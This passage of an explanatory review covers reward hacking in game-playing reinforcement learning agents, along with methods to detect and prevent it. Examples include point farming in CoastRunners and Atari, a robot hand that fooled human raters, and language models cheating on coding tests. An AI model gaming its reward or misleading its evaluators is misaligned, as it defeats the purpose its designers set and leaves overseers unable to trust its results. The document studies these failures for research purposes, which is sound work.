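All the learners in these experiments began with little or no knowledge of their task. An agent that already knows how people play might be less likely to settle for an easy reward. Dharna and colleagues describe a case in Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building with them, where this seems to have been true for one agent but not another.

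OpenAI researchers trained a network to imitate people in a large collection of Minecraft videos, then trained it further with rewards for obtaining certain items. The agent learned to click on an item in the recipe book and close the inventory at the right moment. The item then appeared among its belongings and earned it the reward, although the agent hadn't made the item and couldn't use it. It never got any further because it needed a real crafting table to make a wooden pickaxe.

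A second agent avoided the trap. It had trained on videos of only the first few minutes of play, when people nearly always make a crafting table and simple tools. The researchers hypothesize that it was already good enough at making real items to reach the later rewards, which were worth much more than the fake ones. If so, the fake item was a local optimum, and the second agent got past it because it knew the game better, like an agent that starts closer to the door in the coin game. Dharna and colleagues don't say whether the first agent could collect the reward for the same fake item repeatedly, so that agent may not have been farming.

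Knowledge can also help an agent reach an exploit. In NetHack, the agent that hallucinated the Oracle had learned from a language model's judgements, and earlier agents had never found the trick. Dharna and colleagues conclude from cases like this that large pretrained models "supercharge" familiar failures. But they collected anecdotes because they were surprising, which makes their evidence weaker than that word suggests. These anecdotes can show that a capable agent may find a new exploit, but not that capable agents exploit games more often than weak ones.

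Evidence is especially thin for language models that play games themselves. In NetHack, the language model only supplied the reward, and a separate, much smaller network chose the moves. The Minecraft agent had learned from video. None of the exploits that Dharna and colleagues describe in 2026 involves a language model farming points in a game it plays. The researchers didn't set out to survey such agents, so this doesn't mean it never happens.

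The closest case involves text generation rather than a game. A team at OpenAI trained an early GPT model to write text that a reward model would rate as positive, and trained it for too long. However a story began, the model steered it towards a wedding party. In one case, it ended the story and started an unrelated one about a wedding. Paul Christiano, who worked on the model, suggested that the reward model rated weddings as positive with higher confidence than other happy events. If he is right, writing about weddings was the best way to earn that reward, and a stronger model would have had no reason to stop.

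If a language model plays a game from written instructions and hasn't been trained on the score, training hasn't pushed it towards the coin, and it may go through the door because someone told it to. If researchers then train it on the score, the calculations for the coin game apply to it too. To find out whether its knowledge keeps it out of the loop, they would have to give weaker and stronger models the same game and reward, and record how often each ends up looping.

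## Is the fault in the reward, in the game, or in how they combine?

The coin game has a simple reward and a corridor without bugs, yet at some discount factors the best agent never goes through the door. A designer could fix this by changing what earns points or the game itself. Dharna and colleagues sort reward hacking in roughly the same way. In some cases the reward is flawed, and the agent scores well by doing something that the rules allow but the designers didn't want. In others the reward is reasonable, but the environment has a glitch or lacks a rule that the designers took for granted.

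Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that learned to play the shooting game Doom inside a neural network's imitation of it. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing and even put out fireballs that had started to form. These moves don't work in the real Doom, so the fault was clearly in the simulated environment.

Other cases could be blamed on either the reward or the game. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues about early experiments with the StarCraft battles, in which the agents trained without any shaping reward. The agents learned to run out of the area where the researchers' software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in AI then took over their units and fought the battle fairly well, so the agents' rewards went up and the researchers assumed that they were learning to fight. Dharna and colleagues list the case under flawed environments because the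 researchers fixed it by changing the boundary so that the built-in AI no longer took over. They say they would have listed it under flawed rewards if the researchers had instead penalised the agents for leaving the area.

The hiders who ran away forever in the hide-and-seek game are also hard to classify as a fault in the reward or in the environment, because the researchers changed both: they enclosed the playing area and added a penalty for leaving it. Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between these categories "necessarily fuzzy" because the reward and the environment define the task together.

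But if the category depends on the repair, the category can't also explain what was wrong. OpenAI could probably have ended the circling either by giving the boat points for progress along the course or by stopping the targets from reappearing.

### The same reward in a different game

To see what the game contributes, we can keep the coin game's reward fixed and change only how soon the coin comes back. The discount factor in this table is 0.999.

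| Coin comes back after | Value of staying | Value of leaving | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 99.5 | 95.1 | Stay |
| 11 steps | 90.4 | 95.1 | Leave |
| Never | 0 | 95.1 | Leave |

One extra step of delay is enough to change the best policy. Nobody could predict this from the reward alone, because the reward is 1 for a coin and 100 for the door in all three games.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use a formula that separates the two contributions. The value of a policy π is

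J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F(s, a) is the discounted number of times that the policy does so. The sum runs over all states and actions. The designers choose R, but F depends on the game as well as on the policy. If the coin comes back after 10 steps, an agent that stays has a discounted count of 99.5 for taking coins. If the coin never comes back, the same policy has a count of 0.

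The StarCraft battles come close to a real version of this comparison. MA-Trace's agents kept the enemy alive in only one battle, although all the battles used the same kind of reward. The comparison is less clean than in the coin game, because the battles differ in many ways. Dharna and colleagues similarly think that the CoastRunners boat would probably not have learned to circle forever if the course had no lagoon or the targets stood in slightly different places.

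Some rewards depend less than others on the details of the game. If the designers gave points only for reaching the door, the best agent would go there however often the coin came back. Such a reward doesn't guarantee the intended behavior, though. Foerster's agents trained without the points for damage that had led other agents to farm shields, and they still found a way to get reward without learning to fight.

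### When the score counter rolls over

The reward also depends on how the software reads the score. The ALE rewards changes in the score, so if the counter rolls over at one million, a gain becomes a huge loss. Suppose an agent has 999,950 points and earns another 100. The counter now shows 50, so the ALE calculates a reward of 50 − 999,950 = −999,900. Whenever the counter rolls over, the agent's reward is the points it has just earned minus one million.

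Toromanoff and colleagues found this fault in Video Pinball and Defender as well as Asterix, and Ecoffet and colleagues found it in Montezuma's Revenge. It makes comparisons between agents unreliable, because the rewards in an episode add up to the counter's final reading. An agent that earns 1,050,000 points is recorded as scoring 50,000, while a weaker one that earns 900,000 appears 18 times as good. Toromanoff and colleagues note that the rollover also distorts the published Asterix scores of the agents Rainbow and Ape-X, so those scores don't show which agent played better.

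How the score rollover affects learning depends on whether rewards are clipped. Toromanoff and colleagues' agent had clipped rewards, so it lost only 1 point of reward when the counter rolled over, which may be why it kept playing so well. Without clipping, the agent would lose nearly all the reward it had earned and would do better to stop scoring just below a million.

Ecoffet and colleagues' results suggest that their search learned to do this. The search used unclipped scores, and the researchers recorded the highest score it had reached at the end of an episode. In several games, the average over five runs is just under a million:

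- Video Pinball: 999,999
- Yars' Revenge: 999,998
- Frostbite: 999,990
- Q*bert: 999,975

Ecoffet and colleagues don't comment on it, but these numbers are hard to explain without the rollover. A run that went past the limit would have ended with a much lower recorded score, so the best recorded runs ended just before the limit.

In Montezuma's Revenge, where they did patch the fault, their best networks averaged 1,731,645 points, above the human world record of 1.2 million. Without the patch, no one could have seen an agent beat that record.

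Neither part is clearly at fault. A counter normally rolls over when it runs out of digits, and subtracting one score from the next is a sensible way to calculate a reward. The error appears only when the ALE subtracts the score before a rollover from the score after it.

### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse and colleagues define hacking in a way that takes the environment into account. They compare two rewards, such as a proxy and the true reward. The two are hackable, for a given environment and a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

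J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ is the value under one reward and J₂ the value under the other. In other words, switching from one policy to the other improves the proxy but makes the true result worse.

In the coin game, suppose the proxy is the points and the true reward is 100 for the door and nothing for coins. At γ = 0.999, staying is worth 99.5 in points and 0 in true reward, while leaving is worth 95.1 in both. The two rewards rank the two policies in opposite orders, so they are hackable. At γ = 0.99, leaving is worth more under both rewards, so they are unhackable if staying and leaving are the only policies.

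But an agent has many other policies, and they can cause disagreement even at γ = 0.99:

| Policy at γ = 0.99 | Points (proxy) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for one more coin, then leave | 55.6 | 54.7 |
| Wait 9 steps, then leave without the coin | 55.3 | 55.3 |

The proxy reward ranks waiting for the coin above leaving one step earlier without it, while the true reward ranks them the other way round. The rewards are therefore hackable if the set of policies includes these two, even though leaving at once is the best policy under both rewards.

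The paper's main result is that this kind of disagreement is almost impossible to avoid. If the set contains every policy that chooses its actions from the current state, including those that choose at random, two rewards can be unhackable in only two cases. Either they rank all policies in the same order, or one gives every policy the same value and so gives the agent nothing to learn from.

The formula for J(π) helps explain why. An agent can do a little more of one thing and a little less of another by slightly changing the probabilities of its actions. If two rewards value these things differently, some such change will raise one total and lower the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that the result still holds if the set contains only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

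That result no longer holds if the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues show that for any reward and any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, another useful reward ranks the policies somewhat differently but never reverses the order of two of them. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each room at 1. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, but one that gives 1 for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth 2 to the owner rather than 1.

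The proofs hold for any game with finitely many states and actions where the reward depends only on the current state and action, no matter how the game moves from one state to the next. Changing the game can still help, because whether two rewards rank all policies in the same order depends on the game too. If the coin never comes back after the agent takes it, the points can come only from the door. The proxy then equals the true reward for every policy, so the same pair of rewards is no longer hackable.

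The definition is also very strict. The disagreement at γ = 0.99 is only 0.6 points out of about 55, but it counts as much as a boat that never finishes the race. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this strictness and add that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. The definition also counts good policies that an agent would never find while training on the proxy, such as their example of solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. So the theorem shows that designers can hardly ever rule out some conflict between a proxy and what they want, but it doesn't show that most agents will end up farming.

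### When any reward might be wrong

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) describe an agent that has to do well on the true reward but sees an observed reward, which may differ from it. Skalse and colleagues note that this matches their distinction between a proxy and a true reward.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if nothing limits how the observed reward can differ from the true one, no agent can be sure of doing well. In their example, a robot observes a high reward while it stands in the shower. If that reward is corrupt, the robot does badly by staying. But if it leaves to bake cakes, the reward for cakes might be the corrupt one, and staying in the shower might have been better.

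The same problem arises in the coin game at γ = 0.999. Suppose the agent knows that one of the two rewards is false and worth nothing, but not which one. It forfeits 95.1 from the door if it stays and the coins are worthless, or 99.5 from the coins if it leaves and the door is worthless. The agent can keep its expected loss to about 49 in either case by choosing at random, but no policy can guarantee a smaller loss. More practice wouldn't help, because the agent would observe the same rewards in both cases.

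Everitt and colleagues say the result is not surprising, because if every kind of corruption is possible, the observed reward has no connection with the true one. They take it as a reason to state exactly how the two might differ. The result therefore doesn't apply to designers who know something about the errors they face. Toromanoff and colleagues, for example, found no genuine reward below −1,000 in any of their 61 games, and they recommend watching for very large negative rewards and ignoring any caused by a rollover. This works because they know what the error looks like, which an agent couldn't have learned from the reward alone.

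### Farming and tampering

An agent can also corrupt the process that produces its reward, for instance by interfering with a sensor or with the memory where the reward is stored. Skalse and colleagues call this reward tampering. In an Atari game, an agent might tamper by writing a new number into the score counter instead of earning points by playing.

The boat in CoastRunners did not tamper with its reward in this sense. It hit real targets, the game awarded the usual points, and the software passed them on correctly. Even the Q*bert agent with the blinking platforms was not tampering, because it only pressed buttons, and the reward matched the score that the game displayed. In the rollover case, the reward is corrupt, but the agent did nothing to corrupt it.

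Some cases are harder to attribute to either the reward or the game. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that learned to grasp objects from the judgements of people who watched it on a screen from a single angle. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it seemed to be holding it. It earned its reward by misleading the people, without altering the camera or their ratings. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge, and changed neither the task nor how ratings became rewards.

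The NetHack agent that hallucinated the Oracle is another borderline case, because it changed the display that the software checked for success. Skalse and colleagues think the line between tampering and other reward hacking is imprecise. If the state includes the effects of tampering, the designers could in principle write a reward that penalises it, just as they could penalise a boat for going round in circles.

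The distinction still matters for farming. Protecting the score counter would not stop the boat, because its reward was already recorded accurately but measured the wrong thing.

### Is farming a failure at all?

One can reasonably argue that nothing went wrong in CoastRunners. The agent's task was to collect points, and it collected more than human players did. People also play for points, which is why the Asteroids players who lurked at the edge of the screen ignored the rocks. An Atari world record is a point total, often earned over several hours, and it counts whether or not the player earned the points as the designers intended.

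The opposing argument is that the designers' purpose was obvious and the score was only a proxy for it. An agent that doesn't race is no use in OpenAI's racing benchmark, whatever its score. The agent had only the score to follow, but Dharna and colleagues argue that a human player understands that hitting targets is secondary to winning, because people can keep several goals in mind and rank them.

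These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the learning algorithm did what it was built to do and the researchers still didn't get what they wanted. Dharna and colleagues accept both points. They write that the StarCraft agents "did exactly as they were tasked to do", and they blame the camping in NetHack on using the score as an imperfect substitute for progress. They are also reluctant to blame the designers much, since experienced developers expect most rewards to have loopholes.

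Whether farming counts as a failure depends on what the researchers wanted, which can differ between projects even when their agents use similar exploits. Chrabaszcz and colleagues counted the Q*bert glitch as a discovery, while Ecoffet and colleagues filtered out the treasure room curse because they wanted an agent that could get through the game.

The comparison with record-seekers is also weaker than it looks, because many farming agents are bad at scoring. Toromanoff and colleagues complain that the agent looping in Bank Heist never reached a good score. The human record there is far higher, so someone who cares only about points has as much reason to object as someone who cares about the designers' purpose. The agent received clipped and discounted rewards, so it arguably was never playing for the score, but that would be another difference between it and a record-seeker.

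## How can a high score be recognised as farming?

A total score doesn't show how an agent earned its points. If every target in a boat race is worth 10 points, a boat that hits 300 different targets along the course scores 3,000, and so does a boat that hits the same three targets a hundred times each. A graph of the score during training doesn't show the difference either, because it rises whether the agent is learning to play or learning to farm. The agent that learned to farm enemies in Elevator Action would seem to improve steadily on such a graph.

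Comparing the agent's score with human scores isn't enough to identify farming either. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that agents trained on Kangaroo could score fairly well by human standards without completing the level. The agents tended to punch monkeys on the bottom floor instead of climbing up to the baby.

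A sudden huge score, like the Q*bert agent's million points, is a reason to check for farming, but it isn't proof. Ecoffet and colleagues' best agent scored 18 million points in Montezuma's Revenge by completing one level after another.

### Counting progress and places

The easiest check is to record something besides the score, such as levels completed, rooms visited or races finished. Delfosse and colleagues measured how much of the Kangaroo level each agent completed. This measure clearly separated the agents that punched monkeys for points from an agent that was also rewarded for approaching the baby and completed the whole level.

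A progress count can't distinguish farming from ordinary weakness, since an agent that dies in the first room doesn't finish any levels either. It helps to record as well how much time the agent spends in each part of the game. Here is an invented example, in which researchers test an agent three times during training in a game with 12 rooms:

| Training steps | Score | Different rooms visited | Time in the busiest room | Levels finished |
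|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 900 | 9 | 20% | 0 |
| 20 million | 2,400 | 6 | 45% | 0 |
| 40 million | 7,800 | 2 | 97% | 0 |

The score rises more than eightfold while the agent visits fewer and fewer rooms. By the last test, it collects nearly all its points in one place.

The number of rooms visited can also fall because an agent has learned a direct route, but that agent reaches the goal. *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues, 2021) includes heat maps of agents learning to reach goals in a small 3D level, with each spot coloured by how often the agents went there. Early in training the visits covered the map evenly, and by the end they followed a nearly ideal path to the goals. In the invented example, the narrowing is suspicious because of the values in the last column.

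The result also depends on what counts as a place. The Pokémon agent that watched the flowers visited thousands of places without leaving town if every different screen counts, but only one if places are towns. A good Atlantis player would look like a farmer on any such measure, because the guns in that game never move. Someone who knows the game has to choose the places and the measure of progress, and keep both out of the reward, or the agent may learn to inflate them too.

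### Looking at what the agent responds to

A person watching the boat would probably notice the farming within a few laps. However, watching takes longer than counting, and a short clip can mislead, as with the agents in Montezuma's Revenge that walked back and forth until the key returned. Some agents also look the same on video but choose their actions for different reasons.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, tried to make those reasons visible with relevance maps, which they call saliency maps. Their program blurs one small patch of the screen, runs the agent's network again and measures how much its output changes:

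S = ½ Σ (uᵢ − uᵢ′)²

Here uᵢ is the network's number for action i before it converts the numbers to probabilities, and uᵢ′ is its value after the blur. If blurring the ball changes the numbers for three actions from (2, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 2), then S = ½(1 + 0 + 1) = 1. If blurring a corner of the screen changes none of the numbers, S = 0. The program repeats this across the screen and colours the patches where S is high.

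To test the maps, Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to imitate an expert in three Atari games. Some agents saw a few added pixels at the top of the screen that showed the expert's most likely move. Control agents saw random pixels there instead, so they had to learn from the game itself. Both groups played at or above the human baseline, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching. The maps showed a clear difference in all three games, because the agents with real hints responded to the hint pixels.

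The researchers then showed 31 students one agent of each kind playing Breakout and asked which had the more robust strategy. From the video alone, 15 students chose the agent that relied on hints and 11 correctly chose the control agent. After they saw the maps, 8 chose the agent that relied on hints and 18 chose the control agent. This is a clear improvement, but 13 students still didn't give the right answer. The test was also an easy one for the maps, because the researchers had planted the cue themselves and knew where to look.

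The maps did worse with a flaw that nobody had planted. In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Delfosse and colleagues' maps highlighted both paddles and the ball, which seemed sensible, but the agents had learned to follow the opponent's paddle. When the researchers made that paddle invisible, the agents did no better than random play. The opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their vertical positions have a correlation above 99 percent.

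Researchers have often trusted relevance maps too readily. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about agents that 11 papers had based on these maps, only three of which came with any further experimental evidence. They also tested an agent in Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, where the maps strongly highlighted the displayed score. When they changed the score display in several ways, the agent's play got worse by different amounts, but the maps stayed much the same. They recommend using the maps to find hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses by experiment.

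Relevance maps are also hard to use for recognising farming because each map covers one moment, while farming is a pattern over time. An agent that races its boat and one that circles both need to detect the next target, so their maps might look much alike.

Delfosse and colleagues built agents whose decisions a person can read. Their program, SCoBots, starts from a list of the objects on the screen and calculates relations between them, such as distances. It trains a small network on these relations and converts the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to an action. In a skiing game, for instance, the agent steers right if the left flag is more than 15 pixels away. The researchers discovered the problem in Pong by reading such a tree, which compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

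These agents scored about as well as ordinary ones in nine Atari games, so a readable policy doesn't have to play worse. But someone has to supply the object list and choose the relations, and Delfosse and colleagues extracted their objects almost perfectly from the game's memory. The tree also explains only one action at a time, so a reader could see that the agent punches when a monkey is near but would still have to work out that it never does anything else.

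### Changing the game

Hiding the paddle in Pong was more informative than the map because it showed what the agent did when it couldn't see the paddle. Such tests are difficult with the original Atari games because their source code isn't public. *TOYBOX* (Foley, Tosch and colleagues, 2018) therefore provides rewritten versions of some of the games, in which researchers can stop play at any point, move objects and let the agent continue.

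In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall, so that the ball gets behind it and removes many bricks quickly. Observers had taken this as a sign that the agents understood the strategy. Foley and colleagues used the new version of Breakout to test this popular claim. They set up boards with a tunnel that was finished except for one brick, and moved that brick to every position in the wall. An agent that looks for tunnels should hit the last brick quickly wherever it is.

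An agent trained for 10 million steps tended to send the ball to the right, and one trained for 50 million steps sent it to the centre, whatever the board looked like. The second agent averaged 777 of the 864 points available, so its score didn't reveal this weakness.

Another test changed the angle at which the ball set off. The agents coped well with most angles, but the stronger one had trouble when the ball started almost vertically. It sometimes kept hitting the ball straight up and down the middle of the board without making progress. An altered start can therefore uncover a loop that ordinary test games would rarely reveal, although this loop isn't farming because it earns no points.

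A later project, HackAtari, alters the memory of the original games while they run. It grew from 50 variations of 16 games in *HackAtari* (2024) to more than 220 variations a year later. One variation removes the monkeys and coconuts from Kangaroo, so the player can climb safely to the baby. This should work well as a test for farming, because it makes the game easier for an agent that has learned to rescue the baby but removes the source of points for one that has learned to punch monkeys. The score could mislead here too, since even a good player loses the points for monkeys, so the researcher should check whether the agent reaches the baby.

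Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, compared people and agents on 15 games, each with one variation that the researchers expected to be no harder for a person. About 130 people practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and the variation for 15 minutes each. On average, participants did better on the variation in 13 games and worse in Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learn from pixels, lost more than half its performance on the variation in 10 games. SCoBots, which learn from objects, lost less than 30 percent in nine.

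A large drop doesn't show that an agent was farming. The Pong agents were trying to win the point, which is the game's goal, and failed only because they relied on the wrong cue. To test for farming, researchers have to remove the source of the repeated points or make the real goal easier to reach, so they must already suspect where the points come from. Blüml and colleagues also warn that the variations have no common scale of difficulty and that future agents may overfit to them. Researchers still use the variations, as in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers agents trained on 13 Atari games.

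### Studios that look for exploits on purpose

Atari and Williams learned about lurking and the pterodactyl from players, and then had to send out new chips. Game companies now train agents to find such weaknesses before release. An agent that ignores the intended way to play is useful here because it may try things a human tester wouldn't think of.

Bergdahl and colleagues at Electronic Arts built small test levels with deliberate faults. In one level, they left out the invisible surface that stops players from walking through a wall. A scripted agent that followed a prepared route never exposed the fault. The learning agents soon walked through the wall, and a heat map showed their path. In another level, they included five areas where a player gets stuck, and marked where each agent was when its time ran out. The marks clustered in those areas, so a person could spot all five at a glance.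 The system performed about as many actions per second as 3,000 human players.

A similar plot might have exposed the CoastRunners boat, if its races also ran until a time limit. But someone would also have to check the score to tell whether the boat was trapped in the lagoon or staying there for points.

Separately trained agents also tend to find the same exploits. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) tested the computer-controlled goalie in a development version of EA's ice hockey game NHL 26. They trained 20 agents to score against it. Nine learned the same shot from the left of the goal, and the other eleven learned the same backhand from the right. With this method, the developers would have to fix both weaknesses before they could expect to find a third.

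Fuchs and colleagues trained agents one after another and changed the reward each time. Once an agent had found a reliable way to score, later agents got no reward for the same type of shot taken within 2 metres of where that agent had shot. The two main experiments took 14 hours for 10 agents and 48 hours for 30. In both, the agents found the original two shots and eight others. When the researchers first showed results from this method to the development team, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found in sessions lasting hours. The agents were playing an outdated version of the game, from before those exploits were fixed.

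The method relies on a person who knows the game to review each strategy and decide whether it is an exploit. A shot that usually beats the goalie, for example, could exploit a flaw in the game or just be good hockey. Fuchs and colleagues add that exploits are hard to define before anyone has seen them.

A test oracle is a rule that makes this decision automatically. Oracles work best for faults that look the same in every game, like a crash. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that the Wuji system used four oracles based on 1,349 real bugs, and found three new bugs in commercial games that the developers confirmed. Slow graphics are also easy to recognise automatically, because the computer can measure them. In *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* (2022), Tufano, Aghajani and colleagues gave agents extra reward for finding places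 where a game slows down. In a simple balancing game with two simulated slow spots, these agents found at least one in a median of 984 out of 1,000 episodes, compared with 706 for agents trained only to play. Farming is harder to catch with an oracle, because the game may be running exactly as it should.

### Automatic detectors and their error rates

Some researchers have tried to write general rules for reward hacking anyway. Pan and colleagues' detectors compared each agent with a trusted one and were unreliable across tasks. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, combined six detectors and tested them in 15 environments, including five Atari games. Three of the six could apply to farming:

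- One compares the training reward with a separate measure of the true objective, and raises an alarm when the ratio between them becomes unusual.
- Another looks for extreme scores. If the middle half of the scores lies between 1,000 and 2,000, it flags anything above 2,000 + 3 × 1,000 = 5,000.
- The third learns which sequences of three actions are normal, and flags episodes with many unusual ones.

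The first detector could recognise the boat's farming, but only after someone has defined the true objective. Shihab and colleagues had five experts do this for each environment, so the detector depends on the same human judgement as a progress count. The second works only while farming is rare. The Q*bert agent probably triggered its glitch in more than a quarter of its test episodes. A limit set from those episodes would have been well above a million, so the detector would have flagged none of them. The third could miss a boat that circles with ordinary steering movements.

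Shihab and colleagues compared the combined system's results with labels that three experts had assigned by hand to 2,156 episodes. The system's precision was 78.4 percent, so about four in five of its alarms were correct. Its recall was 81.7 percent, so it missed nearly one in five cases of hacking.

The precision would be worse where hacking is rarer. If 100 of 1,000 episodes involve hacking, the system finds about 82 of them and wrongly flags about 22 of the honest ones, or 2.5 percent. If only 10 do, then at the same rates it finds about 8 and raises about 25 false alarms, so about three out of four alarms are wrong.

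The published figures may also make the detectors look more accurate than they are, because Shihab and colleagues chose the detectors' thresholds using the same labelled episodes. The other 13,091 episodes had no human labels, so they counted an episode as hacking when at least three detectors agreed. They acknowledge that this is circular and don't use those episodes to calculate the error rates.

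Methods for detecting cheating by language models make similar errors. *EvilGenie* (2025) tests for cheating on programming tasks, partly by running a model's program on hidden tests. A legitimate program sometimes fails these tests, and a cheating one occasionally passes them, so people reviewed every case that an automatic check had flagged. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers the harder task of finding when in training the hacking began. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, often detected that a model was hacking its reward but dated the start too early or too late.

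*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) avoids much of this uncertainty by planting loopholes in text-based games. Because the use of each loophole is precisely defined, the software can record with certainty whether a language model has exploited it. This allows models to be compared, but the method, like Mhammedi and Cohan's routine for the middle room, detects only exploits that someone described in advance.

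## What prevents it, and at what cost?

### Repairing the game

Once someone finds a loop, the most direct remedy is to change the game so that the loop no longer earns points. Atari and Williams did this with new chips, and Ecoffet and colleagues did it in software when they patched the score counter in Montezuma's Revenge. This kind of fix reliably stops the bug the programmer had in mind.

It does nothing about bugs nobody has found yet. Toromanoff and colleagues found the BattleZone freeze by chance. They saw the same fault less often in Yars' Revenge and think other games probably have it too.

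Suppose a game has five glitches, and on any frame an agent has a one-in-a-billion chance of triggering each of them. The agent needs 200 million frames on average to find the first. If researchers repair each glitch once the agent finds it, the next four take an average of 250 million, 333 million, 500 million and one billion frames. The wait grows with each repair, but the agent still finds all five in about 2.3 billion frames on average, a small fraction of the number Mhammedi and Cohan used on Montezuma's Revenge.

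If the loop involves no bug, preventing it means changing the game itself. OpenAI could have stopped the targets in CoastRunners from reappearing, but the agent would then have trained on a different game from the one people play, so its scores would not have been comparable with human players' scores.

### Limiting the episode

An agent can earn points from a loop only until the episode ends. In the coin game without discounting, for example, limiting episodes to fewer than 1,000 steps removes the reason to farm.

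With discounting, a time limit has much less effect on what the agent learns. At γ = 0.99, rewards more than 500 steps away make up less than 1 percent of the value of staying. The five-minute limit that some Atari researchers use is 4,500 steps, so it caps a farming agent's score but gives the agent almost no reason to stop.

A time limit also hides differences between good agents. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that several strong agents have almost the same published scores in Atlantis and Video Pinball because they all survived until the 30-minute limit. They recommend no limit, which in practice meant 100 hours, and rely instead on their rule that ends an episode after five minutes without reward.

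This rule works well for a frozen game such as BattleZone, where one freeze could otherwise ruin a training run. But every reward restarts the five-minute timer, so an agent that collects one point every four minutes could keep playing for the full 100 hours and collect 1,500 points.

The agents that looped in Elevator Action and Bank Heist trained under these rules. According to Toromanoff and colleagues, the Bank Heist agent learned that bonuses reappear after a level change, and it took the same bonus repeatedly until the game timed out. The missing time limit made farming look better in Elevator Action, where Rainbow's score kept rising after the first half hour.

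Ending a training episode at the first lost life would have stopped the Q\*bert agent that jumped off the pyramid to earn its next life. Toromanoff and colleagues advise against this rule because it gives the agent knowledge about the game that the agent should have to learn, which makes comparisons with other agents unfair. The rule would also have no effect on an agent that keeps collecting points without dying.

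### Paying only for something new

If the designers control the reward, they can reward each item only once. In the coin game, an agent that has taken the coin then earns nothing more by staying, while the door is still worth 100 points. Pleines and colleagues rewarded each map position only once in Pokémon Red, and Whidden's higher novelty threshold had a similar purpose.

The same idea could stop agents from collecting points without end in StarCraft. The benchmark could reward damage only when it brings an enemy's combined health and shield to a new low. The agents could then be rewarded for at most 150 points of damage to each Zealot, however often its shield recharged.

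One drawback is that the reward now depends on the past. The same hit on the same Zealot may earn points or nothing, depending on how weak the Zealot was earlier, and an agent without memory can't tell which. The designers would have to add the lowest value so far to what the agent observes.

Another drawback of counting each target only once is that playing well sometimes requires repetition. In a three-lap boat race, the boat would earn nothing from targets on the second and third laps. Rewarding the furthest point reached in the race would fix this, since the boat would keep earning points on every lap but gain nothing by circling in the lagoon. But someone would then have to define and measure progress for that particular game, and researchers often use the score to avoid that work.

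### Shaping rewards that cancel out

Designers often add a shaping reward for intermediate steps because the real goal is too hard to reach by chance. This reward can create a loop that was not in the original task. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm wanted an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

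Suppose an agent riding a bicycle earns 1 point for each metre it moves closer to a distant goal. If it rides in a circle with a radius of 30 metres, half of each lap brings it about 60 metres closer and the other half takes it the same distance back. It earns about 60 points a lap and ends each lap where it started. If it also lost 1 point for each metre it moved farther from the goal, a lap would earn nothing.

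Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give a similar example with a football robot. The designers want the robot to score goals, and they also reward it for getting the ball. The robot "vibrates" against the ball, touching it continually, and never tries to score. If a goal is worth 100 points and a touch is worth 1, two touches a second earn 120 points in a minute, more than a goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that some well-known failures of this kind come from shaping rewards that lack a particular form. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

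F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting, γ is 1 and the extra reward is simply the change in potential. If the agent goes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and back to s₀, it receives

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₀) − Φ(s₂)] = 0

On a circuit of any length, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the shaping rewards sum to zero and the agent gains nothing from them by going round in circles.

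Klassen (2016), in slides that present the paper under the same title, gives a small example. A bicycle can move forward or back along four positions. Each move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal beyond the last position earns 100. If every forward move earns 3 extra points, moving forward and back earns (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1 point, so an agent with unlimited time scores more by repeating this than by finishing. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions, moving back also loses 3 extra points. Moving forward and back then yields 2 − 4 = −2 points, the same as without the shaping.

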